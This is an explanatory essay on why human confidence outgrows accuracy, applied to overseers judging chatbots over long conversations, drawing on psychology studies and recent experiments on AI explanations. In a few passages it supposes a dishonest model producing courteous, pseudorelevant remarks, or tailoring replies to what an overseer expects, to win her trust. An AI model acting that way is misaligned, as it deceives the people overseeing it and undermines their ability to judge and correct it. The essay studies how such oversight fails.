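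People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, while those who had been together longer were more confident only about sexual history. Neither group was significantly better at predicting the pattern of their partner's answers. On a different measure, which compared average scores across couples, more involved people were more accurate about activities.

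Couples who feel they don't know each other may break up early, which would leave the more confident ones in the long relationships. To avoid this problem, Swann and Gill followed 40 college roommates who were strangers before the semester began.

| | Start of semester | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 63% | 70% |
| Average correlation between predicted and actual answers | 0.42 | 0.47 |

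The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not. With only 40 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, so accuracy may have risen, but less than confidence did. Swann and Gill also checked how well the predictions ranked the roommates on each questionnaire. Those results were mixed, with accuracy falling for abilities (from 0.46 to 0.15) and personality (from 0.87 to 0.69) but rising for self-esteem (from 0.02 to 0.39).

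Some of the accuracy had little to do with knowing the roommate. Swann and Gill compared each person's predictions with the answers of randomly chosen other students. For self-esteem, the predictions matched these strangers' answers about as well as the roommate's (0.56 against 0.58 after six weeks). Participants could look perceptive just by knowing what students are generally like. An overseer who correctly predicted that a chatbot would be polite, apologise readily and often use numbered lists could likewise think she knew that chatbot well, even though the same predictions would be right about most chatbots.

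Swann and Gill suggest that people's confidence in their judgments of someone depends on "representational richness", which is how much well-connected information their impression contains, whether or not that information helps them judge accurately. A woman who knows that her boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church may feel surer that he has had few sexual partners, because all three seem to fit a moral person. In a third study, 55 people described their dating partners in writing and predicted their partners' answers to questions. Those in longer or more involved relationships had richer impressions, judging by their descriptions and how fast they answered, and people with richer impressions were more confident. These results are consistent with the idea that time together raises confidence by making impressions richer, but they are correlations from one small sample. Gill, Swann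 and Silvera examined the source of confidence more directly.

In five studies reported in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990) asked people to predict which of two responses a particular person would give in situations including hypothetical dilemmas, staged laboratory events and everyday life. Some made predictions about a roommate and others about someone they had interviewed. Both groups were overconfident. Plous puts the gap between confidence and accuracy at roughly 10 to 15 percentage points in this work and a companion study, which together covered more than 10,000 judgments.

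In one study, participants could bet either on their prediction or on a simple chance event, and their choices suggested that they meant the confidence they had stated. Living with someone may still teach something, because roommates could be too sure of themselves and yet more accurate than interviewers.

Dunning and colleagues found that overconfidence was most likely when people predicted something unusual. Suppose 80% of students would lend a classmate their notes, but someone is 75% sure that her roommate would refuse. She may have good reasons, but she needs strong evidence to be that confident when most students would say yes. People who made such predictions were wrong more often than they expected. Knowing someone may make these mistakes more likely, because it supplies personal details that seem to justify an exception.

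### Evidence that longer contact helps

Many studies of personality judgment are more favourable. The handbook chapter *Information as a Moderator of Accuracy in Personality Judgment* reviews laboratory experiments and research on real-life acquaintances, and concludes that the evidence supports the common belief that more information improves accuracy.

Carney, Colvin and Hall ran one of the more detailed experiments, reported in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*. They filmed college students getting to know a stranger for five minutes, and chose 30 of the students as targets. Each of 334 judges watched clips of ten targets and rated their mood, personality and intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to clips of 5, 20, 45 or 60 seconds, or to the whole conversation. They compared the personality ratings with an average of reports from the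 target, friends and parents, and the intelligence ratings with a test score.

| Correlation with the target's measured score | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Openness to new ideas and experiences | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
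| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Average, including positive and negative mood | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Accuracy rose with exposure overall, but the gain varied by trait. Judges became much better at recognising extraverts and no better at judging intelligence. The rises for neuroticism and openness were too small to rule out chance. Most of the improvement came within the first minute, and the gain from one minute to five was not statistically significant, although only 24 judges saw the full five minutes.

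People also judged extraversion and intelligence more accurately from later parts of the conversation. Extraversion ratings correlated at 0.29 with the measured scores when the clip came from the first minute and at 0.51 when it came from the third. For intelligence, the figures were 0.11 and 0.30. Carney and colleagues suggest that strangers are nervous at first and act more like themselves later. If so, a longer conversation can help because its later minutes are more revealing, as well as because it provides more material.

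The gains get smaller as contact grows. Carney and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which Blackman and Funder showed observers between 5 and 30 minutes of video of other people. The correlation between the observers' ratings and the filmed people's ratings of themselves rose from 0.22 after 5 to 10 minutes to 0.26 after 25 to 30 minutes. In 2006, Letzring, Wells and Funder found that people judged strangers better after talking with them for 50 minutes than without any conversation, but no better after three hours than after 50 minutes.

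In a larger online experiment from 2019, researchers randomly assigned 431 people to watch clips of eight others for 30 seconds, one minute, three minutes or five minutes each. Accuracy across all traits combined did not change significantly with longer clips, though judgments of extraversion became more accurate and judgments of openness became slightly less accurate.

Observing someone in more situations also helps, but partly because more people do the observing. In *The more the better but more of which* (2020), accuracy rose, with diminishing returns, as researchers added ratings of the same person in further situations by different observers. Much of the rise came from averaging out the observers' individual quirks. Ratings were much more consistent across situations when one observer made them all. Someone who watches a model do five different tasks may therefore see the same character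 each time partly because her own quirks affect every judgment.

These findings don't contradict the evidence on overconfidence. Carney and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy but not their confidence, so the results can't show whether confidence rose faster than accuracy. They do show that extra contact can improve judgment.

### What acquaintance reveals and what it leaves hidden

Extraversion is the clearest example of a trait that shows quickly, because a talkative, energetic person can hardly avoid revealing it in conversation. Intelligence shows a little within seconds, but in these experiments a few more minutes of small talk revealed no more of it.

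Judging less visible qualities seems to take closeness as well as time. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Connelly and Ones found that the more intimately people knew someone, the better their ratings agreed with that person's self-ratings. The increase in agreement was largest for neuroticism and openness and smallest for extraversion. Friends and relatives see how someone behaves on bad days and hear about private worries. But they also hear how that person describes himself, which could raise agreement even where the description is wrong. Swann and Gill say that people in close relationships may seem to judge each other more accurately because relationships built on inaccurate impressions tend to end. They also say that studies following the same people over time have not consistently found that accuracy improves.

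Honesty is harder to judge, because a liar controls what the other person sees. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised only 47% of the lies. People who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard or watched the speaker. Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard the person they are talking with as honest, so taking part in a conversation may make a judge more trusting.

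People's confidence that they can tell whether someone is lying is only a weak guide to whether they are right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found an average correlation of only 0.04 between confidence and accuracy across 18 samples. Judges who had a closer relationship with the speaker felt more confident. More recent research suggests that confidence is a better guide when people can tell lies from truths at all, but they often can't.

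Swann and Gill's participants had to predict how someone would describe himself across many parts of life. Most of the time, people only need to know how a friend or partner will behave towards them. Swann and Gill did not test this narrower kind of prediction, but they think it may be considerably easier and its accuracy more closely related to confidence. If that carries over to chatbots, an overseer who feels sure after a long conversation may be right about how the model will behave with her next time but still know little about how it behaves with other users.

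## Why does confidence keep rising after accuracy has stopped?

Much of what a chatbot writes in a long conversation resembles what it wrote earlier. An overseer who treats the fortieth careful, polite answer as new evidence may grow more confident in her verdict long after the conversation has stopped improving it. Psychologists have also found that people trust a judgment more when it comes to mind easily and trust evidence more when it fits together. They tested these ideas on judgments about people, grades and coins, so applying the findings to chatbots takes some guesswork.

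### Evidence that repeats itself

A simple model shows how much difference redundancy could make. Its numbers are an illustration, not data.

Suppose half of all models are good and half are bad, and an overseer scores each message for how trustworthy it seems. A good model's messages score 0.5 on average and a bad model's −0.5. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer averages the scores and calls the model good if the average is above zero. With one message, zero lies half a standard deviation from the model's true average, so she is right about 69% of the time.

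If the messages were independent, their random variation would cancel out, and the average of n messages would have a variance of 1/n. After four messages, its standard deviation would be 0.5, so zero would lie one standard deviation from the mean and she would be right 84% of the time. After 16 messages, zero would lie two standard deviations from the mean, and she would be right 98% of the time.

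But messages in one conversation share a topic, a tone and a reader with her own quirks. Suppose this gives any two messages from the same model a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1) × 0.5) / n, which means that n messages are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.5)

independent ones. Four messages are worth 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. The distance to zero is now 0.5 × √1.6 = 0.63 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 74%. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

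| Messages read | Worth in independent messages | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy she expects if she assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 74% | 84% |
| 16 | 1.9 | 75% | 98% |
| No limit | 2 | 76% | 100% |

Accuracy can't rise above about 76% because half of the variation in each score is shared by every message in the conversation. Adding messages averages out the other half but not the shared half. Two messages whose scores shared no variation would therefore allow the same accuracy as an endless conversation.

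The overseer who assumes independence reaches the same verdicts as a statistician who knew about the correlation would, because both call the model good whenever the average is above zero. They would disagree only about how likely they were to be right.

If redundancy is the main cause, overconfidence should grow fastest when new material most resembles the old, and more slowly when the overseer changes the subject or starts a new conversation. This explanation fits Slovic's handicappers, whose later facts often repeated earlier ones. It fits Oskamp's judges less well. Each instalment they read covered a different part of Kidd's life, so their confidence may have grown for another reason.

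### The ease of a rich impression

Swann and Gill's correlations could not show whether rich impressions cause confidence. *On the Genesis of Confidence* (Gill, Swann and Silvera, 1998) tested this in five experiments.

In the first experiment, 87 students each watched a videotaped interview with a student of the opposite sex. Everyone heard the interviewee talk about studies, career plans and home town, but for some participants the experimenters silenced the part of the tape where the interviewee agreed or disagreed with 15 statements about attitudes and behaviour. The experimenters told some participants beforehand which qualities they would judge, and told others only to form an impression. Participants then predicted how the interviewee had answered questions about sexual history, abilities and looks, and gave the probability that they were right.

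The people who heard more and knew what to listen for should have formed the richest impressions. They were more confident than the others, but no more accurate. Two further groups also knew what to listen for, but said what they thought the interviewee was really like instead of predicting answers. Average confidence was 51% in the group that heard less and 70% in the group that heard more, again with no significant difference in accuracy. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but they are very unlikely to have missed one as large as the rise in confidence.

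Another group heard the full interview after a warning that some people in the study would receive unhelpful information. Their confidence was not significantly lower.

Gill and colleagues think that richness raises confidence through fluency, which is how quickly and easily a judgment comes to mind. In the second experiment, they timed the answers of 101 men. Men with rich impressions took an average of 7.9 seconds per question about the interviewee's sexual history, against 9.7 for the others, and were slightly more confident (3.7 compared with 3.4 on a five-point scale). After the researchers adjusted for fluency, the difference in confidence disappeared. The results for accuracy were mixed. On one measure, the men with rich impressions were better at predicting how the interviewee rated herself but worse at predicting her sexual history.

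People might also answer quickly because they already feel sure. To test whether ease itself produces confidence, the researchers had 54 students spend five minutes writing about the meaning of either "ambition" or "intelligence", supposedly for a separate study. They then all watched the same three-minute tape of a man talking about himself. The students were more confident in rating him on the trait they had written about than on the other, even though the writing had taught them nothing about him. Similarly, an overseer who spends the morning drafting a definition of honesty may feel surer that afternoon about whether a model is honest.

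Some kinds of uninformative detail raise confidence and others do not. In the fourth experiment, 116 students rated a fictional student called Lisa, spent 30 seconds reading six facts about her, and rated her again. One group read irrelevant facts, such as that she lived within walking distance of the campus. A second group read facts that seem to bear on a judgment but don't, such as that she liked renting old movies and mysteries with her friends. Gill and colleagues call these facts pseudorelevant. A third group read relevant facts, such as that she had helped to build houses for disadvantaged people. The table gives each group's average confidence on a nine-point scale.

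| Facts about Lisa | Confidence about her kindness | Confidence about her intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | No significant change | No significant change |
| Pseudorelevant | 2.3 before, 3.6 after | 3.4 before, 4.0 after |
| Relevant | 2.1 before, 5.0 after | 2.7 before, 5.3 after |

People distinguished good evidence from poor, since relevant facts raised their confidence most. But facts that had no bearing on the judgment also raised it somewhat. Lisa was fictional, so the researchers could not score accuracy. They relied instead on seven graduate students, who thought that neither the irrelevant nor the pseudorelevant facts suggested she was more or less kind or intelligent than average.

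A chatbot can supply a lot of pseudorelevant detail. It may name a favourite novel, make a modest joke or write thoughtfully about its own limits, all of which seem relevant to its character. If overseers respond as Gill and colleagues' participants did, these details will raise their confidence even if dishonest models make such remarks as often as honest ones.

In the last experiment, 37 men listened to a tape and then predicted a woman's answers. Some heard passages from Kahlil Gibran's *The Prophet* and were 38% confident on average. Others also heard *The Prophet*, but the experimenter falsely told them that the tape contained a hidden interview with her. They were 51% confident, although they knew no more about her. Those who heard a real interview were 70% confident. For predictions of how she rated her own abilities and looks, accuracy was 0.37 for the first group, 0.10 for the misled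 group and 0.59 for the interview group, so the misled group may have done worst. An overseer who remembers spending three hours with a model may similarly become more confident just because of the time she spent.

On the fluency account, rehearsal should also raise confidence. Gill and colleagues point out that recalling an impression repeatedly can make it come to mind more easily without changing the information behind it. Oskamp's judges answered the same 25 questions four times, so some of their growing confidence may have come from practice at giving the same answers. Researchers could test this by asking one group of overseers for a verdict every half hour and another group only at the end.

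### Evidence that fits together

In the model of redundancy, the overseer merely ignores the correlation between messages, but people may do something worse. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973), participants predicted students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. The researchers told them that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests were highly correlated in only one pair.

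The uncorrelated pair of tests was the better guide to grades. If each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, two uncorrelated tests together would have a correlation of 0.57 with grades, while two tests with a correlation of 0.8 between them would have only 0.42. Yet participants were more confident with the correlated pair. Ignoring redundancy alone would not explain this, because it would have left them equally confident with either pair.

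Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people predict the outcome that best matches the evidence, and feel confident if the match is good. For example, people predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C. Correlated tests usually agree, so they usually point to a single outcome. Kahneman and Tversky call the resulting unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

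Knowing about the problem doesn't necessarily remove it. Kahneman and Tversky describe experienced Israeli army officers who predicted how candidates would do at officer training school. The officers knew of research showing that their predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the results. With evidence that weak, they should have predicted mostly middling grades, but they predicted the two highest grades as often as the school awarded them.

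*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes a similar result with student teachers. One group of participants read accounts of practice lessons and rated each lesson's quality. Another group read the same accounts and predicted how good each teacher would be five years later. The two groups gave the same ratings, although a single lesson reveals little about how someone will teach in five years. An overseer makes this mistake if she has one excellent conversation with a model and predicts equally excellent behaviour across a year of public use.

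### The strength and weight of evidence

Tversky and Dale Griffin later developed this idea by distinguishing the strength of evidence, meaning how strongly it points one way, from its weight, meaning how much to trust it. A glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate.

An example from Tversky and Kahneman's paper shows the difference. An urn contains red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws 12 red and eight white. The odds that the urn is mostly red are 8 to 1 for the first person and 16 to 1 for the second. Yet most people think the first person has much better evidence, because 80% of the balls that person drew were red.

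Tversky's 1990 report to the US Air Force, *Decision Under Conflict*, includes a draft of the paper he and Griffin published in 1992. In one experiment, 16 students knew that a coin, when spun, landed on one side three times out of five on average, but they didn't know which side. After seeing the results of some spins, they gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. The three samples below should have made them equally confident.

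| Spins | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 77% | 80% |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 77% | 67% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 60% |

The students paid far more attention to the proportion of heads than to the number of spins. They were slightly overconfident with the small, lopsided sample and much too cautious with the large, balanced one.

A short meeting can likewise produce a strong impression with little weight. In another of their experiments, students interviewed each other for five minutes and then predicted how they and their partners would play a game in which each could cooperate or compete. They were about equally confident in both predictions, at 84% for themselves and 83% for their partners, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and only 68% of the time about their partners.

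This helps explain why an overseer might be overconfident after ten minutes, but not why she would become more so over three hours. If she considered only the proportion of good messages, her confidence would stay about the same as the conversation went on, and with enough independent evidence she would end up underconfident. Redundancy among the messages makes underconfidence less likely in practice. Seventeen spins of a coin provide 17 independent pieces of evidence, but the 17 messages in the earlier illustration amount to fewer than two.

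Another of Griffin and Tversky's findings better explains why confidence grows. People ask how well evidence fits the hypothesis they have in mind, and give too little thought to how well it fits the alternative. The researchers told 50 students that a coin had landed heads nine times out of 12, and asked how likely it was to be of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a type that lands heads 50% of the time, the correct answer was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative was a type that lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct answer rose above 99%, but the median answer was only 80%.

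Suppose an overseer decides early on that a model is honest. Each courteous, sensible answer then fits her verdict. A dishonest model could give the same answers, but she may not consider that. Her confidence can rise with every answer even if none of them helps her tell whether the model is honest. This would also explain why Oskamp's judges changed fewer of their answers as they read on. A chatbot that adapts its replies to its user could make the problem worse by supplying more of what she expects.

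On this account, uninformative detail can also lower confidence. Griffin and Tversky cite an experiment in which people became less sure that a man was a child abuser after learning that he managed a hardware store. The job is not evidence either way, but it does not match most people's picture of an abuser. An overseer's confidence may therefore fall when a model writes something odd, even if good models write such things as often as bad ones.

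These explanations can all be true at once, and they are compatible with Tsai and colleagues' suggestion that people forget how little of the extra information they can use. But each needs a different experiment to test it. To test redundancy, researchers could hold the number of messages constant and vary how much they overlap. To test fluency, they could have overseers rehearse a verdict without giving them anything new to read. To test the role of an early verdict, they could ask some overseers to commit to one after five minutes and others to wait.

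### Is overconfidence a statistical artefact?

Some psychologists doubt that there is much overconfidence to explain. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers often create it through the questions they choose and the way they measure it. They reviewed studies in which people answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people.

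Researchers who write quizzes tend to include surprising facts, and sensible guesses fail on those questions. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared ordinary sets of questions with sets that researchers had drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world.

| Type of questions | Sets | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 95 | 73% | 64% |
| Randomly drawn | 35 | 73% | 72% |

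With randomly drawn questions, overconfidence almost disappeared.

The other part of the objection concerns the hard–easy effect, the pattern Plous noted of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Chance differences in scores produce some of this pattern. Suppose everyone's true accuracy and confidence are both 75%, but by luck half of them score 80% on a short quiz and the other half score 70%. The unlucky half will seem overconfident by five points and the lucky half underconfident by five.

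The limits of the scale can also inflate average confidence. On a question with two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who is only guessing can overstate her confidence but can't go below 50%, so random errors in using the scale raise her average. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own data for both problems, the relation between difficulty and overconfidence shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer clearly different from zero.

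Researchers had found underconfidence when they analysed people's stated probabilities as a function of the true ones, and overconfidence in studies of calibration. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, explained how random error in the judgments can help produce both. If someone's stated confidence is partly noise, she will mark some answers at 95% only because random error raised her rating, so fewer than 95% of the answers she marks at that level will be correct.

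These criticisms probably account for some of the overconfidence in the literature, but not all of it. Juslin and colleagues compared selected and randomly drawn sets of hard questions, matched for accuracy, and found overconfidence of 10 points for the selected questions and still 5 points for the random ones. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, also concludes that some overconfidence remains with representative questions. He adds that those who attribute it to random error seem to mean something different by the word than the psychologists they criticise.

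Griffin and Tversky tried to avoid trick questions by asking 111 students about events in the following two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. The students were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. The two sides also disagree about the hard–easy effect. Tversky (1992), in the final report of *Decision Under Conflict*, says it occurs because people neglect the weight of evidence, while Juslin and colleagues think it is mostly a product of measurement.

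Oskamp's choice of questions can't by itself explain why his judges grew more overconfident, because the questions never changed. Difficulty can't explain it either. In Juslin and colleagues' review of selected questions, each extra point of accuracy went with about 0.7 points less overconfidence. The judges' accuracy rose by 1.8 points, so their overconfidence should have fallen by roughly one point.

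Random error doesn't explain the growth either, unless the judges' confidence ratings became much noisier as they read. Their ratings were closest to the bottom of Oskamp's scale after the first instalment, so errors would have inflated early confidence more than later confidence, making the growth look smaller than it was.

Selected questions could still produce growth in one way. Learning more about someone usually helps to predict what that person will do, so people may be right, in general, to become more confident as they read. They may seem overconfident only because a researcher has chosen questions on which the reading doesn't help. This could be true of Oskamp's experiment, which had tempting wrong answers. It is a less natural explanation for Tsai and colleagues' study, in which football fans predicted the results of real games and still gained more confidence than accuracy.

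## Do explanations make people think they understand more than they do?

A chatbot usually gives reasons with its answers, and an overseer can also ask why it refused a request or changed an answer. After three hours she has read dozens of explanations, some of them about the model itself, and she may feel that she knows how the model works. People often feel that they understand zips and can openers too, but lose that confidence when asked to explain how one works.

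In 2002, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their test. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

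Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain them than before. The first experiment had only 16 participants, but they found the same result in several variations. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, point out that the drop in ratings was much smaller for facts and stories, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence would have produced a drop for every kind of knowledge.

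People can easily test on their own whether they know a fact. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru can try to recall it and see if a name comes to mind. To find out whether she understands how a zip works, she would have to work through the whole chain of causes, and she might not notice a missing link.

People may also confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

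Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea with 83 students, who rated a list of objects and then explained a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some rated their general understanding, as in the original experiment, and others rated how well they understood the physical workings. When students rated the physical workings, the drop in ratings after explaining disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zip. So people may have been right at first that they understood what a zip does, but the researchers then tested them on how it works.

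An overseer could make the same mistake. If her employer asks how well she understands a model, she may think of how easily she gets good answers from it. She may rate herself lower if he asks how well she knows what makes it refuse a request.

### What the drop in ratings measures

A fall in people's ratings of their own understanding shows that they changed their minds, but it shows that they were overconfident at first only if the second rating was closer to the truth.

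In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson discusses regression to the mean as a rival explanation for the drop in ratings. An unusually high first rating is probably too high partly by chance, so the next one will tend to be lower even if the person has learned nothing. But regression should also raise unusually low ratings, and it doesn't obviously explain why ratings of devices fall while ratings of procedures do not.

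People's ratings of their own understanding also fall for things they have not tried to explain. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain how a zip works then said they knew less about how snow forms. Wilson had participants explain six devices and rate six others they had not explained, and the ratings of the unexplained devices fell even further. Wilson notes that in two of the studies by Meyers et al., ratings also fell, though by less, among people who only copied out an explanation.

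This suggests that some of the drop comes from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap. If people overrate their understanding of most things, this loss could still improve their calibration, but an overseer would not learn from it which of her beliefs about a model were wrong.

Researchers have found the illusion for devices, political policies, economic and historical issues, and mental disorders. FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that three preregistered attempts failed to replicate a further finding, that people take more moderate positions on policies after trying to explain them. An overseer who discovers that she can't explain a model may likewise feel less knowledgeable but keep the same verdict.

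### Other people's knowledge

The illusion may arise partly because people do not separate what they know from what others know. Nearly everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why. Wilson describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easily accessible, although they had learned nothing about how the phenomena worked.

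In a related 2015 study, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had searched the internet for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly, as if they had mistaken access to information for understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that asking an AI could have the same effect, and that people may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible because a chatbot answers faster than a search engine and leaves the user less to piece together.

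According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when somebody explains things to them. They may understand the visible part of a phenomenon and assume that they also understand the mechanism behind it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost confidence because they had to produce the explanation themselves. When a chatbot produces the explanation, the overseer may never discover where her own would fail.

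### Longer explanations from language models

With language models, researchers can vary the explanation while keeping the answer the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a model's answers to exam or trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without looking anything up or seeing the model's internal probabilities.

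Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with none. The typical long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one between 24 and 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

People gave answers a higher probability of being right when they came with long explanations than with short ones, and a higher probability with short explanations than with none. Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and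 0.57 with none.

The extra hundred words therefore raised people's confidence without helping them judge whether to be confident. The models' internal probabilities did contain useful information, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. In a separate experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the cases in which the model's stated certainty matched its internal probability, such as when it wrote "I am not sure" and the probability was low. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. A short phrase can evidently help more than a paragraph of reasons if it reflects something the reader cannot otherwise see.

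These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the explanations. On the exam questions, they also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and were right about as often as the model. When they overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time and the model's were right 39% of the time. By contrast, a physicist could look for the faulty step in a long derivation, but would have nothing to check in a nine-word answer.

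The models are also several generations old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and the researchers chose questions that the models got wrong between 37% and 50% of the time. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so the same level of confidence in their answers would be closer to their actual accuracy. But that doesn't show whether people would be any better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

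In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) varied the style of advice rather than its length. They gave 98 people 40 claims to judge true or false. After a first answer, participants could ask for advice, which the researchers had written in one of eight styles. The styles included a plain statement of the key fact, probing questions, distracting context and deliberate absurdities.

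On average, advice raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. The clearest gains came from plain facts, step-by-step reasoning and, surprisingly, advice containing absurdities. Confidence rose under all eight styles of advice, but three brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy. One of those three, which surrounded the key fact with distracting context, was the style participants liked best.

Sabouri and colleagues regard the study as exploratory, with good reason. They tied each claim to a single style and used only five claims per style, so an awkward set of claims could make a style look useless. Participants may also have become more confident partly because they were answering the same question again, as Oskamp's judges did. A group that answered twice without advice would have shown how much of the increase came from repetition.

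### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Explanations affect both how sure people feel about an answer and what they do with it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Participants looked for sources to confirm details and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

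The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

| | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Adding sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |

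Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. These contradictions arose naturally in the models' responses, so the inconsistent explanations may have been weaker in other ways too.

Explanations and sources both made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The second effect may matter more for an overseer, because a good explanation might stop her from asking a question that would have exposed a problem. Sources, however, also gave people a way to discover that an answer was wrong.

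An earlier, smaller study suggests that any supporting material may make people more confident, not just explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with no help, with retrieved passages, with an AI's explanation or with both. Those who had help averaged more than 0.6 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgments were wrong. People who read only explanations were less confident than people who read the passages, but explanations are the kind of supporting material that a chatbot supplies most easily.

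Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got a different result. They asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI system's verdict on each of eight factual claims or to do more research. Everyone saw the verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. One group saw only this. Another also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

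| | Accepted the verdict when it was right | Accepted the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the type of explanation had no detectable effect on participants' confidence or their trust in the system. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect, but it showed no sign of the clear rise in confidence that Steyvers and colleagues found.

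The most likely reason is that Warren and colleagues' participants could read documents containing the evidence without leaving the page, and all but three of the 208 did, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only the model's text to judge from. Earlier studies gave people links to outside sources, but most participants did not click on them.

The explanations still changed how people worked. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People with explanations were about as confident as the others, despite looking at less evidence. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less, but this correlation can't show whether trust caused the difference.

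The documents also contained misleading clues. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, so participants tried to guess how reliable each source was. Some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics, although unreliable sources can supply statistics too.

An overseer can check what a model writes about vaccines or wind turbines against sources. If it writes that it refused a request out of concern for a third party, she has no source to check, but she can compare the explanation with what the model does next.

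### Following an account and predicting behaviour

Suppose a model refuses to describe how to open a lock and explains that the information could help a burglar. The overseer can easily follow this explanation, but she understands the model's behaviour only if she can also predict what it will do when a locksmith asks, or when somebody asks how burglars choose a house. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match what they actually understand.

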